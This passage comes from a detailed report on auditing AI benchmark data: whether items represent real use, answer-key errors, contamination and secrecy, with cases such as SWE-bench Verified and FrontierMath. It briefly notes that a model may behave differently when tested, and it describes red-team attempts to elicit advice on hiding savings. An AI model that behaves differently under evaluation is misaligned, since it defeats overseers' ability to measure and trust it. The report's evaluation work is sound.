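The agency's estimate of the mix is also uncertain, but this matters less. If it sorted 200 enquiries, the standard error on the share of complex ones would be about 3.5 percentage points. Each extra point of complex enquiries lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so this uncertainty adds roughly 0.7 points of error. The agency could correct the largest error in the company's figure by spending a day sorting enquiries.

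Weighting cannot correct for a type of enquiry that has no test items. Suppose that a tenth of all enquiries are in languages the company has not tested, and that the rest divide evenly between simple and complex. The tested 90% contributes 0.9 × 86% = 77.4 points to the overall score. The untested 10% could contribute anything from zero, if the assistant always fails in those languages, to ten points, if it never does. Before allowing for sampling error, the agency can therefore say only that the overall score is between 77.4% and 87.4%, a range as wide as the untested share of use.

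The company might propose assuming that the assistant does equally well in every language, which would bring the estimate back to 86%. The report should label this as an assumption. Chen's study of τ-bench gives some reason to doubt it, because how often one agent's runs broke down depended heavily on the customer's language.

The bounds may still be enough for the agency to decide. If the agency requires 75% accuracy overall, the assistant passes even in the worst case. If it requires 85%, the assistant would need to get at least 76% right in the untested languages, so the agency knows to test those next.

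All of this holds for only one period. If the government introduced a new benefit and complex enquiries rose to 70%, the score would fall to 82% even if the assistant stayed the same. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured such *drift* in English prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Their similarity measure gives a score near 0 when two sets of prompts differ greatly. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, while prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, averaged 0.05. This suggests that an evaluator may introduce more error by borrowing another region's questions than by using last year's.

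Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on one group's prompts and compared each with a model trained on prompts from the group it would serve. Across 192 such settings, the mismatched model lost 73% of the head-to-head comparisons on average, which doesn't mean that its accuracy fell by 73%. The mismatch may also matter less for larger models with broader training. The finding a checker can use is that the prompts themselves change, which holds whichever model answers them.

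### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

European law makes representative test data a duty for some systems. Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also be complete in view of the system's intended purpose. ("Validation data" here means data for tuning a system during development, which has little to do with validating a test.)

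Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, a copy of the article with the Act's definitions inserted, defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation of the AI system" that confirms its expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. The definition does not specify who must carry out the evaluation. Under paragraph 2, developers must also examine their data for possible biases and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. Paragraph 4, as summarised in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.10*, requires them to account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

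According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, the standard covers labels as well as data. It therefore applies to a test's reference answers. If developers build a high-risk system without techniques that involve training models, the duties apply only to the testing data under the amended paragraph 6, reproduced in *Article 10 Data and data governance*.

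These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The invented assistant only gives advice, so it may fall outside the list, but the agency could write the same standard into its contract. The agency would then have to decide what "sufficiently" means, because the article sets no number. The phrase about intended purpose helps, because the company would struggle to call its test data complete for a public website if a tenth of the public writes in languages that the test leaves out.

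### What pilots and comparisons have found

Suitable test data are scarce. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications tested included a hospital's report summariser and an airport's chatbot. Finding or generating relevant test data was a major difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases, and no other problem came up in more than five.

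The testers rarely found suitable test data ready-made. Public benchmarks served for general risks such as toxic content, but only five of the applications used them. To test accuracy on an organisation's own documents, the testers had to write or adapt test items. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but they needed new annotations before a program could score against them. The pilot is evidence of how hard it is to get good data, but the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot can't show how much poor data distorted the scores.

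A NIST pilot provides some evidence of that distortion. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: avoiding television spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them misbehave, and in *field testing*, where people used them for ordinary purposes. Annotators then rated the conversations for risk.

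NIST published example scores for one application in each scenario. The table shows the average score across the five annotation questions that appear in both the fixed-prompt and the field results. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean higher risk.

| Scenario | Number of fixed prompts | Risk score, fixed prompts | Risk score, field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television spoilers | 3 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
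| Meal planning | 8 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Travel planning | 5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The fixed prompts made the meal planner look much riskier than it was in ordinary use, and made the travel planner look safer. The content of the meal prompts may explain the first result. All eight concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and they included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for the food "the more raw, the better", while field testers planned meals around their own needs. With so few prompts and one application per scenario, the scores are weak evidence about fixed prompts in general, but they show that the error can go in either direction. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an unrepresentative test makes a system look safer than it is in use.

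*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared ClimaQA, a benchmark whose questions a language model had generated from textbooks, with climate questions that people had put to chatbots. A language model sorted the questions by topic, intent and expected form of answer. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points larger in the benchmark than in real use. Fact lookups made up to 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 points more than in real use. People asked more often for advice or help with writing, and they asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered.

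Even when Liu and colleagues looked at atmospheric science alone, the benchmark's questions differed from the public's in purpose and form. Adding questions on policy would therefore have fixed only part of the mismatch.

The study is also somewhat useful to an agency that has no chatbot traffic yet. The three sources of real chatbot questions had very similar topics, scoring between 0.94 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Questions people asked one another on Reddit were also very similar to those they asked chatbots. The evidence covers only one subject and one benchmark, but it supports using letters and calls to human staff as a first sampling frame until real chatbot traffic can replace them.

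Test prompts may also be worded differently from real ones. According to *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), prominent benchmarks tend to contain formal prompts that resemble standardised tests or technical documents, while real users write informally and leave out context. In the invented example, "What is the savings limit for housing support?" and "got made redundant, bit put by, can u help with rent" may call for the same rule, but a system that handles the first may still fail on the second.

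### Synthetic items

When real questions are hard to get, evaluators often have a language model write them. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed contained such questions. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Verify AI used a model to generate questions from the document that a road safety chatbot relied on.

Generating questions from documents biases the test data in a predictable way, because each question has its answer in the source document and tends to reuse its vocabulary. A model that wrote questions from the benefits guidance would seldom produce one that reflects a person who has the wrong benefit in mind, or whose problem the guidance doesn't cover. The search tool would also find the right passage more easily, because the question would share words with it. ClimaQA's heavy emphasis on textbook science may have a similar cause.

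Synthetic items are most useful for adding to strata that the evaluator already knows have too few items. At Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with staff to define types of traveller, then used people and a language model to write many unusual requests for each type. The results can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the evaluator chose how many of each request to include.

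*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) illustrates the difference with a benchmark of 234 tasks, each in seven versions, giving 1,638 test items. The simulated user behaves rationally in one version and departs from the ideal in some way in the other six, so six-sevenths of the items involve a difficult user. This is a sensible way to compare kinds of difficulty, but nobody has shown that six out of seven real users behave like this, so the overall average doesn't describe performance for any known population of users. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) also criticises benchmarks with simulated users for relying on simplified models of users and narrow scenarios.

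A checker can test whether synthetic items look real by mixing 50 of them with 50 real enquiries, removing identifying details and asking experienced benefits staff to say which are which. If staff get nearly all of them right, the checker should ask which features they used to identify the synthetic ones, since the assistant may be responding to the same features. If staff do no better than guessing, the items look real, although the proportions of different kinds of enquiry may still be wrong.

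Large numbers of synthetic prompts can also create false confidence about rare failures. A guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report argues against relying on brute-force testing on the ground that it takes about 10,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which is about 63% for 10,000 prompts. This calculation holds only if the prompts are a random sample of real use, which simulated prompts are not.

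### Items that models have failed

Some test designers keep only the questions that a model gets wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure how reliably the best models handle tasks that people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The researchers ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one model failed at least once. They then wrote variants of each question and filtered them similarly, using seven models. They also dropped any original question that fewer than three of four people could answer. After further quality checks, 544 items remained, in 136 groups of four.

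The five best models got 96% to 98% of these items right on a single try. Their failure rate on everyday easy questions is probably lower than the remaining 2% to 4%, because Kelly and colleagues discarded the questions that none of the panel had failed. They say that the items are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. Their finding that 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception may not apply to everyday queries either, since that share depends partly on how many picture questions remained after filtering.

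The selection has less effect on comparisons between models. A model that helped to choose the items is at a disadvantage, because the designers picked questions that it or its peers had failed, sometimes by bad luck. But 16 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues compared came out after the items were collected. They also report that models did about equally well on the original questions and the variants. Google's Gemini model generated the images for most of the picture items, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to ordinary photographs. However, models from other companies scored highest on those items, so the images gave Gemini no obvious advantage.

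Testing an updated assistant only on the enquiries it previously failed doesn't measure how well it works overall. Suppose the agency collects 1,000 real enquiries and the assistant gets 920 right. The company updates the assistant and retests it only on the 80 it got wrong, of which it now gets 48 right. The company could report a score of 60%, or say that it had fixed 60% of the errors. If the new version still gets the other 920 right, its overall accuracy has risen from 92% to 96.8%. If the update broke 5% of those, its accuracy is only 92.2%. The test result is the same in both cases because the test leaves out those 920 enquiries.

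Selection can also raise a score, as it did when the company deleted the 40 questions its assistant had got wrong. Whether selection raises or lowers the score, the checker needs to know which items the designers considered and whether anyone had seen a model's responses when choosing among them.

### Open-ended systems and worst-case tests

Whether test data are representative depends on the claim they support. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed population of uses, so no test could represent them all. But anyone who reports that a model "answers 92% of questions correctly" implies a population of questions, and a checker can ask which one. If the developer cannot say, the claim should be limited to the 500 questions in the test.

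A developer who doesn't know how people will use a model can still publish results that others can adapt to their own use. In the invented example, the assistant's score for any mix of questions is 96% minus 0.2 points for each percentage point of complex ones. An agency with 30% complex questions would expect a score of 90%, and one with 80% would expect 80%. Neither could work this out from the single figure of 92%. The method assumes that the complex questions in the test are about as hard as each agency's own. An agency can check this with a small sample. The method cannot cover uses that nobody has thought of, so the objection still holds for those.

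The other objection comes from people who test for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon is looking for the worst case, which a random sample of ordinary conversations would almost never contain. Such an evaluator is right to ignore typical use, because one genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* do something dangerous, however unusual the prompt.

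If a model fails every task in a test of a dangerous ability, the evaluator can conclude that it lacks the ability only if the tasks cover the ways in which a capable attacker might use the model. The target population then consists of those attackers, their methods and the steps they would need help with. An evaluator can leave out an important step just as the benefits company left out whole languages. Coverage is harder to establish here because nobody has a log of future attacks to sample from. When a benchmark measures a dangerous ability only indirectly, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use threat models and subject experts to build evidence for the link between the benchmark and the ability. Separately, a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

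Worst-case results do not show how often a system will fail in ordinary use. Suppose testers make 200 attempts to get the benefits assistant to explain how to hide savings from the agency, and 30 succeed. The 15% success rate describes these attempts, not the share of the public who will receive such advice, and the agency should not average it with the results for ordinary questions.

### Checks for the auditor

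An auditor who examines whether test data suit their intended use should:

1. **Get the population in writing.** The statement should name the users, the kinds of question, the languages, the route by which people reach the system and the period. If the developer has no such statement, the auditor should report that nobody can assess whether the data are representative.
2. **Map the items to the construct.** Someone who did not write the items should assign each one to a part of the construct and list the parts that have few items or none.
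3. **Trace where the items came from.** For each source, the auditor should ask who would be missing from it, and compare it with at least one other, such as call records if the items came from emails.
4. **Ask for the rejected items.** The auditor needs the candidates, the rule for choosing among them, and the name of any model whose responses influenced the choice.
5. **Sample real use independently.** For the invented assistant, two people who have not seen the company's results could each sort 200 recent enquiries into strata. Where they often disagree, the definitions of the strata are too vague to support weights.
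6. **Recalculate the score.** The auditor should weight each stratum by its share of real use, give bounds wherever part of the population has no items, and report severe cases separately.
7. **Examine synthetic items apart from real ones.** If the system scores much higher on the synthetic items within the same stratum, they are probably too easy, and the auditor should recalculate the score without them.
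8. **Run some items through the live product.** A hundred items that cover all the strata will reveal a large difference between the tested configuration and the one that the public uses. A difference of three or four points would need many more.
9. **Set a date for the next sample.** The auditor should also name events that would bring it forward, such as a change in the benefit rules or the addition of a new language to the website.

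## Are the test data correct and unseen by the model?

Questions that match what the public asks can still give a misleading score if the answer key is wrong, or if the model learned the questions and answers in training. It is hard to guard against both, because publishing a test makes it easier for outsiders to find errors but also makes it more likely that a model has learned the test.

### Defects in test items

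A wrong reference answer is only one of the ways an item can fail. The examples in this table are invented.

| Defect | Example from the benefits test | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The reference answer gives last year's rate | Too low if the assistant is right, too high if it repeats the error |
| Ambiguous question | "Can I get help with my rent?", with no mention of savings | Too low, because a sensible response may not match the key |
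| Several right answers | Two benefits cover the same cost and the key names one | Too low |
| Unsolvable task | The answer depends on a letter that nobody attached | Too low |
| Scoring test that rejects valid solutions | A program passes only responses containing the words "reduced rate" | Too low |
| Duplicates | One question appears four times with different names | One case counts four times, and the score looks more precise than it is |
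| Unclear origin or rights | Staff copied questions from claimants' letters without permission | None, but the company may be unable to show the items to an auditor |

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found several of these defects in nine public benchmarks that ask a system to apply written rules to a case, as the benefits assistant does. One of them, RuleArena Tax, includes a form on which taxpayers must subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program that computed the reference answers did not replace negative results with zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090, which turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387, so a system that followed the form was marked wrong. When Xiao and Cai restored the missing step, 27 of the 300 reference answers changed.

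Other items had questions and answers that did not match. In ConditionalQA, a benchmark built on policy documents, one question asks who may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting *other than* a colleague or a union representative, and the stored answer lists both. A LegalBench tax question comes with an extract from the law that omits the tax rates needed to answer it. PolicyGuardBench contains identical items with conflicting labels, so any system that gives the same response to the same input will lose at least 61 of the 11,545 marks in its strict test set. A short program can find exact duplicates like these, and an auditor should run one before paying an expert to read the items.

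A faulty method can also produce a correct answer. The reference program for one tax case in DeonticBench counts the taxpayer's father twice and leaves out the taxpayer, and the two errors cancel. Anyone who checks only the final figure will approve the program. These errors would matter if the evaluator used the program to write answers for new cases.

Problems with where test data came from rarely affect scores, but they can determine who may see the test. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), Larson and Leach audited 400,000 scanned pages that came from litigation against American tobacco companies and became a standard test of document classification. They found sensitive personal data in 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. After they replaced these details with invented ones, a classifier they tested on 445 CVs gave every CV the same label as before.

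### How to audit an answer key

An audit of the key has five steps:

1. **Draw a random sample from all the items.** The sample must include those the system passed. The auditor should draw it, or watch it being drawn, so that the developer cannot steer the choice.
2. **Have two experts answer each question blind.** They should not see the key, the system's responses or each other's answers. They need the rules in force on the date of the test, and they must be free to reply that a question has no answer or has several.
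3. **Adjudicate.** Where the two experts and the key do not all agree, a third expert decides. It helps to hide which of the three answers came from the key, since people tend to defer to it.
4. **Correct the key.** The auditor records the old answer, the new one, the source and the reason, then searches the rest of the test for the same fault. If one answer uses an outdated rate, others probably do too.
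5. **Re-score the stored responses and publish both scores.** This works if only the key has changed. As Xiao and Cai point out, a change to the question itself requires new responses.

Experts also make mistakes, so the third step matters. Xiao and Cai considered reversing one ConditionalQA answer but rejected the change as a false alarm after rereading the source.

An audit can also find that errors barely affect the results. *LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for image generation, relies on 46,700 marks that people gave to generated images. It had second reviewers independently repeat 15% of the marking, and experts had to settle 9.2% of that subset. It then checked a random sample of 5,604 marks and corrected 3.34% of them. After wider corrections, the scores moved by 0.3 percentage points on average and 0.9 at most, and the ranking stayed the same. Errors may also be concentrated in the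 more detailed labels. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, had two reviewers check every item, and changed only five verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" but 165 labels for the type of risk or failure.

Language models can help check an answer key for errors, but the share of errors they catch is unpredictable. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, a pair of AI judges caught about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator had found in one group of images, and almost none in another. An auditor who uses a model to check an answer key should have people review some of the items the model did not flag.

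### Six wrong answers in a hundred

Suppose that the auditor of the invented test draws 100 of the 500 questions at random, and the experts find six wrong reference answers. The best estimate is that 6% of the key is wrong, or 30 answers. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that works well with small counts, shows how far off this might be:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

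Here p is 0.06, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, or from 14 to 62 wrong answers. (It is a little too wide in this case, because the sample makes up a fifth of the whole test.)

Thirty wrong answers in the key could put the assistant's score of 92% (460 out of 500) off by as much as six points in either direction. If the assistant gave the same wrong answer as the key every time, 30 of its passes were undeserved and its true score is 430, or 86%. If it gave the right answer every time and was marked wrong, its true score is 490, or 98%. With 62 wrong answers in the key, the true score could be just under 80%.

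The auditor can narrow the range by reading the assistant's responses to the six questions. Suppose four matched the wrong answer in the key, one was right but lost the mark, and one was wrong either way. After correction, the assistant loses four marks and gains one, a net loss of three in the sample of 100, so its estimated score falls from 92% to 89%. The standard error of that change is about 2.2 points, so the original score could still be right. To estimate the error rate to within two points either way, the auditor would need to check about 260 questions, and by then it may be simpler to check all 500.

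A test can contain wrong answers even if a random sample of them shows no errors. If 3% of the answers in a large test were wrong, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is about 0.048. As a rule of thumb, when a sample has no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% would take a sample of 300 with no errors.

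### Why auditors must also check the passes

Experts' time is expensive, so evaluators often check only the items that a model got wrong. Suppose the benefits company's staff check the assistant's 40 failures, find ten wrong reference answers, and give the assistant credit for those items. The score rises from 92% to 94%. This correction can only raise the score, because nobody checks the 460 passes, some of which the assistant may have earned by matching a wrong reference answer. The staff also can't use the ten errors among the 40 failures to estimate the error rate among the passes.

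SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark to have had such an audit. In each task, a model must fix a reported fault in real open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each screened by three engineers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

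They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one test called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

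The 138 tasks are 27.6% of the benchmark, and the audit shows that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are defective. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

It later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the tasks, the hidden tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The engineers said the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark covered too little of the requested work, so an incomplete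 fix could pass. An auditor who looked only at failed attempts would miss this defect. A model that failed all 249 tasks the engineers judged broken could score at most 66%, so the best models, which had reached 80.3%, must have passed many of them.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports physicists' explanations for 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to the question or reference answer, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model. On four of the benchmarks, however, they reviewed only questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by the model. One of the four was HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. After the researchers removed 86 defective questions from its 202, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The removals alone could account for this rise,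 because 47.3% of 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, which is 83% of the remaining 116.

Ansari and colleagues respond that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly, so they were not just the ones it found hard. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how many defective questions the model passed. Their result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, is more convincing because the physicists reviewed every question, regardless of the model's answer. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The old scores clearly understated the model's ability, though the size of the correction on the other four benchmarks is less certain.

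Two further papers illustrate how evaluators should report the results of such checks. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of Islamic scholarship, used trial runs of models to pick 462 questions for expert review, and the experts corrected 112 of them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions for which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked 998 of the flagged questions and confirmed that 23.8% had wrong keys. The paper states that this is not the error rate of the benchmarks. The table shows how much the error rate among flagged questions can differ from the rate for a whole benchmark.

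| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Defective, as a share of those reviewed | Defective, as a share of the whole benchmark (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 59% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (human review) | 286 | 87% | 34% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 88% | 43% |
| IslamicTurathBench | 462 | 24% | 3% |

Starting from the failures does less harm when a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer by accident. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in October on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which have long numerical answers. It at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that the model had solved. The experts who had contributed those problems rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, and the corrected solutions agreed with the model's. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

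The experts rechecked those solutions because the model disagreed with them, so a wrong solution that the model agreed with could have survived. But two people, or a person and a model, working separately will rarely reach the same wrong number to several digits, so agreement is good evidence that the key is right. The evidence is weaker for problems that contributors solved with help from AI, because the contributor and the model may share a mistake. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also discovered that two questions did not specify a convention. They widened the key to accept the conventions used in those runs, but a later model that makes another reasonable choice could still lose a mark unfairly.

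### How models come to see a test

*Contamination* means that the model's training data included test items or their answers. It most often happens through the public web. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects that many model developers use for training, and anyone can copy the projects' code, fixes and release notes.

Contamination can also happen when test questions are never published. When an evaluator sends questions to a model through its developer's API, the developer receives them and may keep them. A developer that pays for a test may own the questions. Staff could also fit the invented assistant to the test without any training, by rewriting its standing instructions after each run on the same 500 questions until the score stopped rising. This would make the score as poor a guide to performance on new questions as contamination does, although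 it is not contamination in the strict sense.

Learning the benefits rules from the agency's published guidance does not count as contamination, because the assistant is supposed to know them. Legitimate knowledge is harder to distinguish from contamination in software tests. A model could pass one SWE-bench task only by adding a parameter that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. The model may have learned this from release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it still had information that the task was meant to withhold.

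### What each detection method can show

| Method | What a positive result shows | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the test items | The items, or close copies, were there | Paraphrases and translations; outsiders rarely have the training data |
| Ask the model to recite an item or its answer | The model has memorised it | Items that improved the model's responses but that it cannot recite |
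| Look for a *canary string*, a unique code that evaluators put in test files so that developers can filter them out | The model saw a file containing the code | Copies without the code |
| Measure how predictable the model finds the exact wording | The wording is unusually familiar | Paraphrased copies; stock phrases can also cause false alarms |
| Compare scores on old and newly written questions | The model does better on questions it may have seen | Small effects; the new questions may also be harder |
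| Look for agreement with wrong reference answers | The model and the key share a source | Contamination of items whose answers are right |

OpenAI used the second method on SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the description, official fix and hidden tests for each task, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. One judge model rated how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given away the answer. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact code change.

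This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks or their sources. It does not show how many points the exposure added to any model's score, because OpenAI published examples rather than a rate. OpenAI also suspected exposure because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

A comparison with new questions comes closer to measuring the effect, but it takes many questions. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 new benefits questions of the same kinds as the company's 500, and the assistant gets 84 right. The gap is eight points, with a standard error of about 3.9, so the true gap could be from almost nothing to nearly 16 points. Some of the gap may be due to the new questions being harder. To check this, the evaluator can give both sets to experienced benefits staff who have seen neither. If the staff find them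 equally hard, exposure becomes the more likely explanation.

### Agreement with a wrong key

A correct response is weak evidence of contamination because a capable model would produce it without having seen the answer key. A wrong response that matches an error in the key is stronger evidence. Suppose the correct weekly rate for an invented benefit is 87.65, but the key gives 84.20. A model that works from the current rules would be unlikely to answer 84.20, so this response would suggest contamination.

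Larson and Leach's audit of RVL-CDIP is a large-scale example. They estimated that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, yet the best reported model agrees with the labels 98.8% of the time. If the test portion has the same error rate as the whole collection, that model must have reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. They also found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which would help a model reproduce the wrong labels. But the training pages contain the same kinds of labelling mistake, so a model could also learn to make them without having seen any test pages. For instance, nearly a third of the pages labelled as letters had the wrong label.

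The invented assistant's answer may also have an innocent explanation, because its search tool could have found the same outdated leaflet that the company's staff used for the key. To check, the auditor can remove the leaflet and ask again. If the assistant still answers 84.20, the model probably learned the figure in training, though perhaps from another copy of the leaflet. The best evidence of a leak is an error found only in the key, such as a typing mistake. An evaluator can plant a few such errors in a secret test and leave those items out of the score. If a model later repeats them, the test has almost certainly leaked.

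A model's answers can also show that it is not relying on a memorised answer key. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI corrected the wording of a public problem in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had correctly answered the problem as mistakenly worded. A model reciting the stored answer would have given a different number.

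### NIST's sequestered tests

The surest way to prevent contamination is to keep the test data from model developers. On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on sequestered data. Organisations can take part as data providers, who submit an unpublished dataset and a task to find out how leading models perform on that task, or as model providers, who submit a model to find out how it compares with others on the same data and measures.

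NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on human genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events. The programme started with results from a single example model. In the road map, NIST (2026) sets out four phases of growth and hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests. NIST will publish each model's scores by name, with measures of uncertainty.

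NIST treats the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data, because there are so few tasks. The agency in the benefits example could not rely on AITE yet, because none of the three tests resembles its use. Sequestering the data does not correct errors in the answers, so someone with access still has to audit the answers.

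### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when few people can check a test. It began as 300 original problems by expert mathematicians, many of which would take a researcher hours to solve, and Epoch later added 50 harder ones. Twelve of the 350 are public. Secrecy was supposed to keep the rest out of training data.

But a developer had most of them. As Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems, owns them, and has both the problems and the solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. An outsider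 has no way to verify such a promise. (What the funding means for Epoch's independence is a separate matter.)

OpenAI receives the questions but not the solutions for the 50 holdout problems. This is a partial safeguard, since the company cannot train a model on the official answers but can ask its own experts or models to solve the problems. A holdout set can also support a score only if it existed when the developer ran the test. The economist Paul Romer complained in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that one Epoch official had suggested the set already existed while another said the team was still working on it.

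Epoch can test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else. A company whose models are tested on the benchmark can therefore decide whether outside experts may check the answers. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that, after human review, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. This release came a year and a half after Epoch announced the benchmark.

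Outside mathematicians might have reported the errors sooner if they had seen a small random sample of the problems. With 42% of problems defective, a random sample of 12 would contain at least one defective problem more than 99% of the time, and five on average. The mathematicians would still have had to recognise the errors, which the original reviewers had failed to do, but many more people would have been looking.

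Secrecy also makes disputes about a score hard to settle. The physicists who worked with Ansari and colleagues could not obtain the official solutions to CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, so they derived their own. Graded against those solutions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions in their original wording. Its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues think that most of the gap comes from differences in how the two evaluations worked, but they cannot show exactly where the evaluations differ without the official solutions.

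### Who should hold the test

A test cannot be both completely secret and fully open to inspection, but several arrangements reduce the conflict. The simplest is to give the test to a custodian that does not build models and can show the items to an auditor without a developer's permission. The custodian can then invite outside experts to check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the error rate, the kinds of error and the experts' names, so that readers learn how good the answer key is without seeing the questions.

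The custodian should also record who has had access to the items and answers, and since when. Any developer on that list should promise in writing not to train on them or use them to tune a product. An auditor can't verify the promise directly, but can compare the developer's scores on those items with its scores on items it has never seen.

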